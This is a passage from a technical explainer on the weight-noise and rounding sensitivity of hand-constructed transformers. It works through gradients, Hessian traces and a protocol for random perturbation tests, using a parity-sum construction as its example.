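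To turn this into a gradient for a whole matrix, Lintilhac and Shaikh borrow a technique from Deora, Ghaderi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Multi-head Attention*. They replace the matrix $W$ with $W + \Delta$, expand the output, and drop everything beyond the first power of $\Delta$. Whatever multiplies $\Delta$ in the remaining term is the gradient. Take a head that reads the rows of a matrix $G$, uses a query vector $q$, and projects its average onto a vector $w$. If a single matrix $W$ does the work of both the query and key matrices, the output is $w^\top G^\top \operatorname{softmax}(G W^\top q)$, and its linear term is

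$$w^\top G^\top \big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)\, G\, \Delta^\top q .$$

The gradient is therefore the outer product of $q$ with the row vector $w^\top G^\top (\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top)\,G$, and its norm is the product of their lengths. A lemma from Deora and colleagues bounds the row vector's length by $2\,\max_i |G_i w| \cdot \max_i \|G_i\|$, where $G_i$ is row $i$ of $G$. The number of positions doesn't appear in the bound, so a head's sensitivity to its scores need not grow with input length.

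An implementation that stores the query and key matrices separately has different gradients from one that stores their product, so the gradient must be taken with respect to the weights that the tester will perturb.

**Feedforward layer.** With a residual connection, the Jacobian is $I + W_2 R\, W_1$, where $R$ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each hidden unit whose input is positive and 0 for the others. The gradient for the hidden biases is $g\,W_2 R$, which dominates the worked example below.

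**Layer normalization.** Write $s = \sqrt{\operatorname{var}(v) + \varepsilon}$ for the divisor and $\hat v$ for the normalized vector of $d$ entries. Then

$$\frac{\partial \hat v}{\partial v} = \frac{1}{s}\left(I - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top}{d} - \frac{\hat v \hat v^\top}{d}\right).$$

The two subtracted terms remove errors that shift all entries equally and, when $\varepsilon = 0$, errors that only stretch the vector. Every other error is multiplied by $1/s$, so a small standard deviation magnifies the small errors that remain.

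### The Hessian trace at zero loss

Papers on training usually describe sensitivity by the sharpness of the loss instead of the gradient of the output. For a construction that computes its target exactly, the two are nearly the same thing. Take the squared loss on one input, $L = (T_\theta(x) - f(x))^2$. Differentiating twice gives

$$\nabla^2 L = 2\,\nabla T\,\nabla T^\top + 2\,\big(T_\theta(x) - f(x)\big)\,\nabla^2 T .$$

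If the output is exactly right, the second term is zero. The trace of $\nabla T\,\nabla T^\top$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\nabla T$, so

$$\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 L = 2\,\|\nabla T\|^2 .$$

Averaging both sides over inputs gives the same relation for the average loss. The relation also agrees with the noise calculation, because to second order, noise of size $\sigma$ raises the expected loss from zero to $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 L = \sigma^2\|\nabla T\|^2$, which is the variance of the first-order output error.

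Ormaniec and colleagues apply the general version of this split, the Gauss-Newton decomposition, to a single self-attention layer and find that its weight matrices can have very different curvature. For a value weight, the part that remains at zero loss depends only on the attention-weighted average of the inputs. For a query weight, it also depends on the key matrix, the value matrix and the derivative of the softmax. In a one-block GPT-2 model at initialization, the entries for the query weights were much smaller than those for the value weights, a difference that a total for the whole network can hide.

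The identity holds only for squared loss. With the logarithmic loss common in classification, the first term becomes $q(1-q)\,\nabla T\,\nabla T^\top$, where $q$ is the probability given to the right answer. Multiplying the output weights by a large number drives $q$ toward 1 and flattens the loss, even though the logit becomes more sensitive to weight changes.

### A construction that adds up parities

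Lintilhac and Shaikh calculated these derivatives by hand for a complete transformer without layer normalization. Its target is a weighted sum of parities:

$$f(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{\omega} c_t\,\chi_t(x)$$

Here $\chi_t(x)$ is 1 if the number of ones among the bits in a set $S_t$ is even, and 0 if it is odd. Any function on bit strings is a sum of this kind, called its Fourier expansion, if the sum can have enough components and negative coefficients. The construction covers expansions with at most $n$ components, positive coefficients and sets $S_t$ that all have $D$ bits. The paper calls $D$ the degree and $\omega$ the sparsity. PARITY has a single component with $D = n$.

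Each of the first $\omega$ positions computes one component. Every position starts with a one-hot code (a vector whose single 1 marks its place) and one entry for the bit. An output position with bit value 0 comes last, so there are $n + 1$ positions.

The first attention layer averages the relevant bits. Position $t$ assigns a score of $2\log n$ to each position in $S_t$ and 0 to all others. After the softmax, a relevant position gets $n^2$ times the share of an irrelevant one:

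$$p_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{n^2}{Dn^2 + n + 1 - D}, \qquad p_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{Dn^2 + n + 1 - D}$$

On long inputs, the average $b$ approaches $k/D$, where $k$ is the number of ones among the relevant bits.

The feedforward layer then looks up the parity of $k$ in a table made of ReLU units. Each even count $j$ gets a step of height 1, built from four units:

$$4D\left[\left(b - \tfrac{j}{D} + \tfrac{2}{4D}\right)_+ - \left(b - \tfrac{j}{D} + \tfrac{1}{4D}\right)_+ - \left(b - \tfrac{j}{D} - \tfrac{1}{4D}\right)_+ + \left(b - \tfrac{j}{D} - \tfrac{2}{4D}\right)_+\right]$$

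The subscript $+$ means that negative numbers become zero. As $b$ increases, this expression rises from 0 to 1, stays at 1 while $b$ is within $1/(4D)$ of $j/D$, and falls back to 0. Odd counts also have four hidden units each, with output weights of zero, so the whole table has $4(D+1)$ hidden units. The first feedforward matrix connects $b$ to every unit with a weight of 1, and the second contains the slopes $\pm 4D$.

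Finally, a second attention layer adds up the components. The output position gives position $t$ a score of $\log(c_t n^2)$ if $t \le \omega$, and 0 otherwise. The exponential in the softmax undoes the logarithm, so the attention shares are nearly proportional to the coefficients $c_t$. The shares add up to 1, so the value vector multiplies the result by $C = \sum_t c_t$ to restore the scale.

### Two relevant bits out of twenty

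Take $n = 20$ and a single component with coefficient 1 that depends on two bits, so $D = 2$. The output should be 1 if the bits are equal and 0 if they differ. If we round the output to the nearer of 0 and 1, the margin is 0.5.

In the first layer, each relevant position gets $400/819 = 0.488$ of the attention, and each of the 19 irrelevant positions gets $1/819 = 0.0012$. The irrelevant positions together get 2.3%, so $b$ differs from its ideal value of 0, ½ or 1 by at most 0.023. The step around each even count is flat for 0.125 on either side, so the table removes this error.

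The flat steps also protect against small errors in the weights. The table's slope is zero on a flat step, so every gradient that passes through it back to the first attention layer is zero too. Small errors in the scores or the averaging therefore have no first-order effect on an active component, but an error of more than about 0.125 in the average still pushes it off the step. The tent in the PARITY transformer has no such flat top.

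The sensitivity moves into the table itself. Suppose both relevant bits are ones, so that $b$ is close to 1. The units for count 0 start at $-0.25$, $-0.125$, $0.125$ and $0.25$, and all four are active. The units for count 2 start at $0.75$, $0.875$, $1.125$ and $1.25$, and two of them are active. Each of these six units has an output slope of $\pm 8$. An error in a unit's bias passes through that slope to the output, and independent errors add up in squares:

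$$\sigma\sqrt{6 \cdot 8^2} \approx 19.6\,\sigma$$

Four of the six units belong to a step that the input has already passed. Their contributions cancel to zero in the exact construction, but independent errors in their biases do not.

The table below gives the squared gradient for each group of weights, with the attention shares at their long-input limits. The last column gives Lintilhac and Shaikh's bounds for the same groups, before they round $D + 1$ down to $D$ in one small term.

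| Weights | No relevant ones | One | Two | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden biases | 128 | 256 | 384 | 768 |
| First feedforward matrix | 0 | 64 | 384 | 768 |
| Second feedforward matrix | 0.1 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 12 |
| Second-layer scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Second-layer value vector | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 130 | 322 | 775 | 1,558 |

The first feedforward matrix has the same slopes as the biases, multiplied by the average $b$ it reads, so its gradient is zero when $b$ is zero. For two relevant ones, the total error's standard deviation is $\sqrt{775}\,\sigma \approx 27.8\,\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.01$ that is 0.28, which gives a first-order estimate that noise pushes the output across the margin in about 4% of draws. Averaged over random strings, the squared gradient is about 388 and the Hessian trace about 775.

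Another zero weight in the value vector's row multiplies the 1 in position 1's one-hot code, which the second layer reads when it attends to that position. Any error in this weight therefore passes directly to the output, with a gradient of 1.

### Exact only in the limit

At $n = 20$, the second attention layer does not put all its attention on position 1. It gives that position $400/420$ of the total and the other 20 positions $1/420$ each. Those 20 positions have no component to compute. They average all 21 bit values evenly and send the result through the same lookup table. If $r$ is the number of ones in the whole string and $h$ is the function the table computes, the output is

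$$T = \frac{20}{21}\,\chi(x) + \frac{1}{21}\,h\!\left(\frac{r}{21}\right).$$

On most strings, $r/21$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75, where $h$ is zero, and the network outputs 0.952 instead of 1. The error is at most $1/21$, or 4.8%, but it takes up almost a tenth of the margin even without noise. With one component and coefficient 1, the error shrinks as $1/(n+1)$, so the construction is exact only in the limit of long inputs. Raising the score from $\log n^2$ to $\log n^3$ would cut the error to 0.25% at the same length.

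The leak has two small effects on the derivatives. When a string has two relevant ones and a typical number of ones elsewhere, the error from the hidden biases is $19.3\,\sigma$ instead of $19.6\,\sigma$. On the 2.6% of strings with 3 to 5 or 16 to 18 ones, the idle positions land on a ramp of the table, so the first layer's value weight has a first-order effect there, with a gradient of at most 0.33.

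The identity between the Hessian trace and the gradient assumes zero loss, but the loss here is 0.0023 on a typical string with even parity, so the term with $\nabla^2 T$ does not vanish. When both relevant bits are ones, that term adds less than 1 to a trace of roughly 1,500, so the identity is still a good approximation.

### Growth with the cube of the degree

The same count of active units works for any degree. When $k$ of the $D$ relevant bits are ones, every step for an even count below $k$ has all four of its units switched on. If $k$ is itself even, two units of its own step are on as well. In both cases, $2(k+1)$ units with nonzero slopes are active. Each slope is $\pm 4D$, so the squared gradient for the biases is

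$$2(k+1)\cdot 16D^2 = 32\,D^2(k+1).$$

At $k = D$ this is $32D^2(D+1)$, which grows as $D^3$ because about $2D$ units are active and each has a squared slope of $16D^2$. A higher degree requires more steps between 0 and 1, so each step must be steeper and more steps contribute error. The standard deviation of the error from the biases rises from $19.6\,\sigma$ at $D = 2$ to $69\,\sigma$ at $D = 5$. For PARITY on all 20 bits it is $518\,\sigma$, so the margin of 0.5 is at least three standard deviations only if $\sigma$ is below about 0.0003.

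Lintilhac and Shaikh prove a bound for every input at once:

$$\|\nabla_\theta T\|^2 \;\lesssim\; 4 + 4\omega\,(2 + D + 32D^2 + 32D^3)$$

This bound is of order $\omega D^3$. For one component of degree 2 it equals 1,556, about twice the true value of 775 when both bits are ones. Most of the gap arises because the proof treats all $4(D+1)$ hidden units as active with slopes of $4D$, while at most half are active and have a nonzero slope. For the biases and the first feedforward matrix, the bound is therefore exactly twice the true value at $k = D$, so the true value also grows cubically.

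The factor $\omega$ arises because all components use the same lookup table, so an error in one bias affects all of them in the same direction. The bound assumes that the squares of the coefficients add up to at most 1. If there are $\omega$ coefficients of $1/\sqrt{\omega}$ each, then on the string of all ones, $\omega$ identical gradients, each scaled by $1/\sqrt{\omega}$, add up to $\sqrt{\omega}$ times the gradient for a single component, or $\omega$ times after squaring.

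Part of this sensitivity comes from the table's shape. The table is flat for $1/(4D)$ on either side of each even count, but for $1/(2D)$ on either side of each odd count, where its value is zero. Moving the outer two corners of each step from $2/(4D)$ to $3/(4D)$ away from the center doubles the width of the ramps and halves their slopes to $\pm 2D$. The table still tolerates an error of $1/(4D)$ at every count, and the error from the biases at $D = 2$ drops to $9.8\,\sigma$.

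The error from the biases also depends on whether the table stores odd or even parity. An earlier version of the work, *A Spectral Perspective on Generalization in Transformers* by Lintilhac, Shaikh and Hahn, defines $\chi_t$ as 1 for odd counts. If the same kind of table stored odd parity at $D = 2$, it would need only one step. The error from the biases would be $16\,\sigma$ when both bits are one, with four units active, and zero when both bits are zero. The growth would still be cubic under either change.

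### Rescaling the feedforward weights

The feedforward layer allows the same kind of rescaling as the query and key matrices. Multiply the first feedforward matrix and the hidden biases by a positive number $s$, and divide the second matrix by $s$. A ReLU unit whose input grows by a factor of $s$ has an output that grows by the same factor, and the division cancels it:

$$\frac{W_2}{s}\,\max(0,\; sW_1 b + s\beta_1) = W_2\,\max(0,\; W_1 b + \beta_1)$$

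The gradients change in the opposite direction to the weights. Those for $W_1$ and $\beta_1$ shrink by a factor of $s$, and the one for $W_2$ grows by $s$. The squared norm of these weights and their squared gradient become

$$s^2\big(\|W_1\|^2 + \|\beta_1\|^2\big) + \frac{\|W_2\|^2}{s^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\|\nabla_{W_1}T\|^2 + \|\nabla_{\beta_1}T\|^2}{s^2} + s^2\,\|\nabla_{W_2}T\|^2 .$$

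Each expression is smallest when its two terms are equal. In the example with two relevant bits, the original weights are far from balanced. The first matrix and the biases have a combined squared norm of 17.5, while the second matrix has a squared norm of 512. The total is smallest at $s = 2.33$, where it falls from 529 to 189. At the same $s$, the squared gradient of the feedforward weights on the string with two relevant ones falls from 773 to 171. The output error from all weights falls from $27.8\,\sigma$ to $13.2\,\sigma$, although the network still computes exactly the same function.

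Increasing $s$ from 2.33 to 3.46 further lowers the sensitivity on that string but raises the norm. Beyond 3.46, both rise. Lintilhac and Shaikh use this rescaling to argue that their own construction is not the best available, since one change of scale lowers both its norm and its sharpness.

Their formula for the norm gives 192 for the second matrix at $D = 2$, which is too low. The entries they list include eight of size 8, whose squares alone add up to 512. The formula counts $16D^2$ once for each group of four units, but every unit in a group with nonzero slopes contributes $16D^2$. The correction doesn't change the order of growth, $D^3$.

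Scaling the noise to the size of each matrix removes the difference here too. With noise of a fixed $\sigma$, comparing two constructions is fair only after balancing both, because the result may otherwise reflect arbitrary choices of scale.

### Checking a gradient by machine

Hand-derived gradients are easy to get wrong, and a computer can check them in two independent ways. Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to the code of the network and returns the exact derivative for each weight, up to rounding. Finite differences use no calculus. Choose a random direction $u$ in weight space and a small step $\tau$, and compare

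$$\frac{T_{\theta+\tau u}(x) - T_{\theta-\tau u}(x)}{2\tau} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \nabla_\theta T_\theta(x)\cdot u .$$

In 64-bit arithmetic, $\tau = 10^{-5}$ usually works well. Rounding errors affect the result if the step is much smaller, as does curvature if it is much larger. Testing a few random directions will reveal almost any mistake, and restricting the directions to one matrix at a time will show where it is.

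The comparison should include weights that are zero. Lintilhac and Shaikh keep only one column of the gradient for the second feedforward matrix, the column that writes the parity. They argue that the other entries of the activation hold positional codes, which do not depend on the weights. But the second feedforward matrix can also write to those entries. Its weights there are zero, and an error in one of them changes the scores of the second attention layer. This effect disappears on long inputs when there is one component, because a single position has all the attention, but it persists when there are several. For example, suppose $n = 20$ and there are two components of degree 2, each with a coefficient of 0.71. On a string where one parity is odd and the other is even with both relevant bits equal to 1, some of the omitted gradient entries are about 1, while the published formula gives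 0. These entries are small compared with the slopes of the lookup table, but they grow with $\log n$, so a bound that depends only on $\omega$ and $D$ cannot hold for arbitrarily long inputs if noise is added to these weights.

Writing the code also requires choices that a formula can leave open. The second attention layer uses the positional codes, so they must be carried past the feedforward layer. Lintilhac and Shaikh mention a residual connection that does this but leave it out of the formula. In the earlier version, Lintilhac and colleagues add the feedforward layer's whole input to its output. If that input includes the average $b$, the entry that holds the parity has a slope of 1 on every flat step instead of 0, and errors in the count reach the output at first order.

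Finite differences and automatic differentiation can both mislead at corners, where a ReLU unit's input is exactly zero and the unit has no derivative. Hand-written weights often produce such inputs. In the PARITY transformer, the middle unit of the tent has an input of exactly zero at position $k$. As the counting weight varies, the logit zigzags, with a peak at the correct weight, so a small relative error $\delta$ in either direction shrinks the logit at a rate of $2k\,T(0)$. A central finite difference gives a derivative of zero because the two sides cancel. Automatic differentiation usually takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be zero, and here it returns $+2k\,T(0)$, which is correct only for negative $\delta$. A tester who relied on either result would miss that errors in both directions do harm. One-sided differences reveal the corner, as does listing every hidden unit whose input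 is zero.

The lookup table in the worked example doesn't have this problem on its active component. With the leaks included, the average stays at least 0.1 from the nearest corner, so a small step cannot switch any unit on or off.

The Hessian trace provides one more test. For a random vector $u$ with independent standard normal entries, the average of $u^\top (\nabla^2 L)\,u$ over many draws approaches the trace. Each draw needs only two gradients of the loss, at $\theta + \tau u$ and $\theta - \tau u$. For an exact construction with squared loss, the average should approach $2\|\nabla T\|^2$. If it does not, the gradient is wrong, there were too few draws, or the network does not compute its target exactly.

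## Checking perturbations of finite size

A gradient describes the effect of a weight change as the change shrinks toward zero. Noise, rounding and further training change the weights by finite amounts, so the output can differ from what the gradient predicts. A tester needs to know how large a change can be before the prediction fails, and what happens to the output beyond that size.

### Where the first-order estimate fails

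A transformer can have a gradient of zero at its exact weights and still fail when they change slightly. In Lintilhac and Shaikh's construction, the lookup table is flat around every count, so the active components give the first attention layer a gradient of zero. For PARITY on 20 bits, the attention average on the string of 20 ones is 1. If the value weight that computes this average is too large by a fraction $\delta$, the average becomes $1 + \delta$. The table still returns 1 up to $\delta = 1.25\%$, but its output falls to one half at 1.9% and to zero at 2.5%. Noise of $\sigma = 0.01$ on this one weight gives the wrong answer in about 6% of draws, although the first-order estimate predicts no error.

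Noise can also push a ReLU unit across its kink, the point where its input is zero. A unit with an input of $-0.1$ contributes nothing to the output or the gradient, but noise that raises its input by 0.15 switches it on, and the next weight may be large enough to amplify the change. In the worked example with two relevant bits out of 20, the nearest kink is typically about 0.11 away when both relevant bits are ones, and the noise in that unit's input has a standard deviation of about $1.85\,\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.02$, the unit crosses its kink in about 0.1% of draws, while the first-order estimate already predicts a wrong answer in 18%, so kinks have little effect on the noise level at which this construction fails. At $\sigma = 0.05$, the unit crosses in 11% of draws, and the first-order estimate is no longer reliable.

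Random errors in attention scores can shift attention to the wrong positions, even though they average out to first order. Suppose a head should read one position, and each of its many competitors has an independent, normally distributed error in its score with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, these errors multiply the competitors' total unnormalized attention by about $e^{s^2/2}$. If the competitors together had 5% of the attention, they get about 8% at $s = 1$ and 28% at $s = 2$. Large activations make such values of $s$ easy to reach. If the vectors at both positions have length 10, noise of $\sigma = 0.01$ on the combined query and key matrix already gives $s = 1$.

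Errors in different matrices also multiply one another. Suppose one weight writes to an unused entry of the activation vector, another reads from it, and both are zero. Each has a gradient of zero because the other is zero. When noise changes both, a signal of order $\sigma^2$ gets through. With $d$ unused entries, these signals add up to about $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}$ times the length of the activation. At $\sigma = 0.01$ and $d = 1{,}000$, that is 0.003 for an activation of length 1. If Chiang and Cholak's PARITY transformer were part of a layer that wide, this error alone would be about 20 times its margin at 100 positions.

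### An exact split of the expected loss

Lintilhac and Shaikh separate the part of the loss that derivatives at the exact weights predict from everything else. If the weights $\theta$ have zero squared loss $L$ on the training set, then the expected loss under Gaussian noise $\Delta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(\theta + \Delta) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 L(\theta) + \frac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Delta^\top\big(\nabla^2 L(\theta + \zeta) - \nabla^2 L(\theta)\big)\Delta\Big].$$

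The first term equals $\sigma^2\|\nabla T\|^2$ averaged over inputs, which is the variance that the first-order estimate predicts. The second term is the remainder, which comes from the Lagrange form of Taylor's theorem. For each draw of $\Delta$, a second-order expansion is exact when its curvature is taken at a particular point $\theta + \zeta$ between the old and new weights.

The lower-order terms vanish because the loss at $\theta$ is zero by assumption, and its gradient is then zero too, since the gradient of a squared error contains the error as a factor. The remainder does not reduce to a trace as the first term does, because the point $\zeta$ depends on $\Delta$.

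The expected loss also limits how often the network can fail. By Markov's inequality, the output error exceeds a margin $m$ in at most a fraction $\mathbb{E}L/m^2$ of draws. For the string with two relevant ones, the first term of the expected loss is 0.078 at $\sigma = 0.01$, so the limit is 31% for a margin of 0.5. The normal approximation gave 4%. The 31% limit does not depend on the errors being normally distributed, but it is valid only if the remainder is added to the first term.

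The formula requires the loss to be twice differentiable between $\theta$ and $\theta + \Delta$, so no ReLU unit's input may change sign there. Lintilhac and Shaikh choose $\sigma$ small enough to make sign changes unlikely. But Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no positive $\sigma$ rules them out, and the split is exact only for draws that stay within one linear region. As the degree $D$ rises, the steps of the table narrow, and so does the range of $\sigma$ for which the condition is realistic.

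### Bounding the remainder

A bound on the remainder has to cover the Hessian at every point that the noise might reach. At a perturbed point the output is no longer exactly right, so the second part of the Hessian, which vanished at zero loss, comes back:

$$\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 L(\theta+\zeta) \le 2\,\|\nabla T(\theta+\zeta)\|^2 + 2\,\big|f - T(\theta+\zeta)\big|\,\big|\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 T(\theta+\zeta)\big|.$$

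The gradient in the first part also becomes harder to bound. In the exact construction, all weight-dependent information passes through a single entry of the vector at each position, so the chain rule needs only two factors, the derivative of the output with respect to that entry and the derivative of that entry with respect to a weight matrix. After a perturbation, every entry can carry information, so Lintilhac and Shaikh replace the single derivatives with full Jacobians and sum over all entries.

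Some terms that were zero now need bounds, because an error may push the average off its flat step. A worst-case analysis then has to assume a table slope of $4D$. The derivative of the average has norm at most $\sqrt2$ with respect to the value matrix and $2\sqrt2$ with respect to the score matrix. With $D = 2$ and one component, the squared gradient norm of the first attention layer could therefore be as large as $8^2 \cdot (2 + 8) = 640$. It was zero in the exact construction, where the bound for all the weights together was 1,556.

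For the remainder itself, they use the inequality

$$\Delta^\top A\,\Delta \le \|A\|_{\text{op}}\,\|\Delta\|^2,$$

where $\|A\|_{\text{op}}$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector. The expected value of $\|\Delta\|^2$ is $\sigma^2 M$, where $M$ is the number of weights. The bound therefore grows with the size of the network, whether or not the added weights matter.

This step alone can overestimate the expected value of $\Delta^\top A\,\Delta$ by a factor of $M$. For a single input and an exact construction, the Hessian is $2\nabla T\,\nabla T^\top$, which has one nonzero eigenvalue. The expected value is then $\sigma^2\|A\|_{\text{op}}$, but the inequality gives $M$ times as much because it treats all of the noise as if it pointed along the eigenvector with that eigenvalue. With the queries and keys combined in one matrix, the construction for $D = 2$ has 2,014 weights at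 length 20 and 13,094 at length 60, and almost all of them are zero.

Lintilhac and Shaikh attribute most of the looseness to a product of three quantities: a bound on the output error, the number of weights, and a bound on the norm of the output's Hessian. Both bounds assume the worst case. A single draw of noise is very unlikely to produce both worst cases at once, and even less likely to point entirely along the direction of greatest curvature.

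### Measuring the remainder instead

Lintilhac and Shaikh also implemented the construction in code, using plain one-hot position codes. They added Gaussian noise to all the weights and computed the trace of the loss Hessian over the full training set. They repeated this for lengths of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 and for functions with different degrees and numbers of components. For each combination, they drew ten random functions and kept the largest result as an estimate of the 90th percentile.

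The change in the trace grew with the length, the degree and the number of components, as the analysis predicts. But it was far smaller than the analytic bound and grew much more slowly. The bound had to be plotted on a logarithmic scale, and the paper describes it as "astronomically larger" than the measured values.

Whether the remainder is measured or bounded analytically affects what can be proved about learning. The expected loss is used in a bound on how well a trained network generalizes, which is informative only if the training set is large enough. For a sum of ten two-bit parities at length 20, that takes 8,192 training examples with the measured remainder and about two billion with the analytic bound.

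However, the measured remainder was not negligible. In a numerical example with the same function, a million training examples and $\sigma = 0.0023$, the sharpness at the exact weights contributes 0.080 to the generalization bound. The measured remainder adds another 0.088, raising the total from 0.239 to 0.327. Leaving it out would miss about half of the effect of the noise, at least for the worst of ten functions.

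These measurements are also indirect. The trace at a perturbed point describes the curvature only at that point. Between kinks, a ReLU layer is linear in its input, and the Hessian there gives no indication of a nearby kink. To find out whether a construction stays correct when perturbed, a tester can measure the output error directly, without computing second derivatives.

They suggest two ways to tighten the theory. The first gives each group of weights its own noise level, with less noise on the sensitive groups. The second estimates the trace numerically instead of bounding it through the largest eigenvalue, which removes the factor of $M$.

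### A protocol for random trials

The following steps apply to any construction small enough to run many times.

1. Run the unperturbed network on every test input and record its margins. Use 64-bit arithmetic, so that rounding errors do not mix with the noise.

2. Choose the range of $\sigma$ from the gradient. The ratio of the margin to $\|\nabla T\|$ is the noise level at which a typical error is as large as the margin. In the worked example it is $0.5/27.8 = 0.018$. Start at a hundredth of this value and keep doubling until reaching ten times it. At the low end, the standard deviation of the output error divided by $\sigma$ should equal $\|\nabla T\|$. The first-order range ends where this ratio starts to change. If the ratio is wrong even at the low end, the gradient contains a mistake or some unit sits exactly on its kink.

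3. Count draws, not tests. Each draw changes the whole network, and all inputs that a tester runs through that network share its errors. Ten draws on 1,000 strings therefore amount to ten independent trials, not 10,000. If none of 300 draws produces a failure, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 draws.

4. Test the inputs most likely to fail. Up to about 20 bits, a computer can run all of the roughly one million strings. For longer inputs, add the strings with the smallest margins to a random sample. For MAJORITY these are the strings with $n/2$ and $n/2 + 1$ ones. For PARITY, include the string of all ones, because errors in the counting weight grow with the count and a random string of 1,000 bits has only about 500 ones. Flipping one bit at a time and keeping each flip that lowers the margin finds further candidates.

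5. Repeat the test at several lengths, each double the last, and record the $\sigma$ at which 5% of draws fail. In Chiang and Cholak's PARITY transformer without the final normalization, the margin shrinks as $1/N^2$ while some gradients stay the same, so the tolerable $\sigma$ should drop to about a quarter with each doubling.

6. Perturb one weight matrix at a time, then only the zeros, then only the nonzero weights, then everything. In the first-order range, the mean squared errors from separate groups add up to the mean squared error from all of them together. A larger total is a sign that errors in different groups multiply one another.

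7. Search for the worst direction as well. Move the weights a short way along the gradient that lowers the margin, recompute the gradient, and repeat while keeping the total change at a fixed length. Start from several randomly perturbed points too, because the gradient at the exact weights may be zero on a flat step. A failure found this way sets an upper limit on the construction's tolerance. A search that finds none does not prove that none exists.

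8. Test every value of $\sigma$ instead of searching for a single threshold. More noise in the same direction can restore correct answers, as it does with the counting weight in the PARITY transformer.

The result should be a failure rate for each $\sigma$ and length. In deep networks, a few draws often have enormous errors, and an average error can hide them.

### Rounding errors

Rounding also perturbs weights, but unlike Gaussian noise, it is proportional to the size of the number and always changes the same number in the same way. Zeros, ones and other powers of two remain exact. In the worked example, the lookup table's weights are simple binary fractions, so storing them in 16 bits doesn't change them, but the attention scores contain $\log n$, which no binary format stores exactly.

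Rounding the activations is usually the larger problem. The format bfloat16, which is common in machine learning, keeps eight significant bits, so it has only 128 values between 0.5 and 1. The PARITY transformer compares the count with positions stored as $i/N$. With 1,000 positions, about 500 of these fractions fall between 0.5 and 1, so roughly four neighboring positions share each value. At that resolution, the network cannot distinguish odd positions from even ones, even if every weight is exact. A running sum of ones in bfloat16 fails even earlier, stopping at 256 because 257 rounds back to 256.

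How rounding errors grow from layer to layer is the subject of an analysis by Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*. They consider a transformer with one attention head per layer and prove an upper bound on the relative error of each output entry. The bound grows exponentially with the number of layers $L$. When all layers are identical, it grows as

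$$\left(1 + 4\sqrt{d}\;\sigma_{\max}\big(|W_k|^\top|W_q|\big)\,\frac{\sigma_{\max}(W_k^\top W_q)}{\sigma_{\min}(W_k^\top W_q)}\right)^{L},$$

where $W_k$ and $W_q$ are the key and query matrices, and $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest singular values, the most and the least that a matrix can stretch a vector. Even if both matrices are identity matrices, a network with $d = 20$ and 40 layers gets a factor of about $10^{51}$. Budzinskiy and colleagues say themselves that the base of the exponent is a generous overestimate.

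This bound is often infinite for hand-built transformers, because their key and query matrices are mostly zeros and the product of the two usually has a smallest singular value of zero. Relative error is also a poor measure for networks that depend on exact zeros, since an entry that should be 0 but comes out as $10^{-16}$ has an infinite relative error. For these constructions, it makes more sense to compare the absolute error at the output with the margin.

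Budzinskiy and colleagues rounded the intermediate values of 40-layer transformers to a fixed number of digits and measured the errors over 5,000 sets of random weights. The mean relative error grew almost exponentially with depth. The median was orders of magnitude lower, so a small share of the networks accounted for most of the mean.

If each layer multiplies the error by an independent random factor whose logarithm is normal with standard deviation 0.5, the mean error after 40 layers is about 150 times the median. The median describes a typical network, but a tester who needs a failure rate of one in a thousand has to look at the tail of the error distribution.

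In the same simulations, the researchers increased the attention scores by scaling up the product of the key and query matrices. The error grew roughly in proportion to the scaling factor at 10 layers and roughly with its square at 20. Constructions often use large scores to concentrate attention on one position. In bfloat16, a score near 1,000 can be off by 2, which changes that position's weight in the softmax by a factor of about 7. Budzinskiy and colleagues recommend computing the scores and the softmax in higher precision than the rest of the network.

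They also find that ordinary layer normalization is less stable than a variant that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. When an entry is almost equal to the mean, the subtraction leaves a small number with a large relative error.

### Correcting errors between layers

A network can keep errors from accumulating by correcting them along the way. Wei, Chen and Ma (2021), in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, add error-correcting layers to networks whose exact activations take only a few well-separated values, such as 0 and 1. They did this to show that such networks can be learned from limited data, but the technique is just as useful for making a construction robust.

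They measure robustness by the all-layer margin, the length of the smallest weight change that makes the answer on an input wrong or undecided:

$$\rho(\theta, x) = \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{such that}\quad m_{\theta + \delta}(x) \le 0.$$

The all-layer margin $\rho$ is a distance in the weights, whereas the ordinary margin is a distance in the output. Because the all-layer margin covers the worst direction, it also gives a guarantee for random noise. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each of $M$ weights has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{M}$, so a network with $\rho = 1/3$ and 10,000 weights tolerates any $\sigma$ comfortably below 0.003, and usually much larger values.

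A toy network from the paper shows how errors build up. It multiplies its input by $d$ weights in turn, all equal to 1, and subtracts 0.5. For an input of 1, the output is 0.5 and the answer is "yes". With $d = 100$, lowering every weight by 0.7% halves the product and brings the output to zero. This change to the weights has a length of 0.07. In general, the all-layer margin shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

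The remedy is to round after every multiplication, using two ReLU units:

$$\operatorname{round}(z) = 3\max\!\big(0,\, z - \tfrac13\big) - 3\max\!\big(0,\, z - \tfrac23\big)$$

The rounding function is 0 below ⅓, 1 above ⅔, and linear in between. It removes an error of up to ⅓ in any one weight before the next multiplication, so the all-layer margin is at least ⅓ at any depth. Rounding also reduces errors from random noise. At $\sigma = 0.05$, the original network with 100 weights gives the wrong answer in about 13% of draws. With rounding, a wrong answer would require some weight to fall by more than ⅓, which is over six standard deviations.

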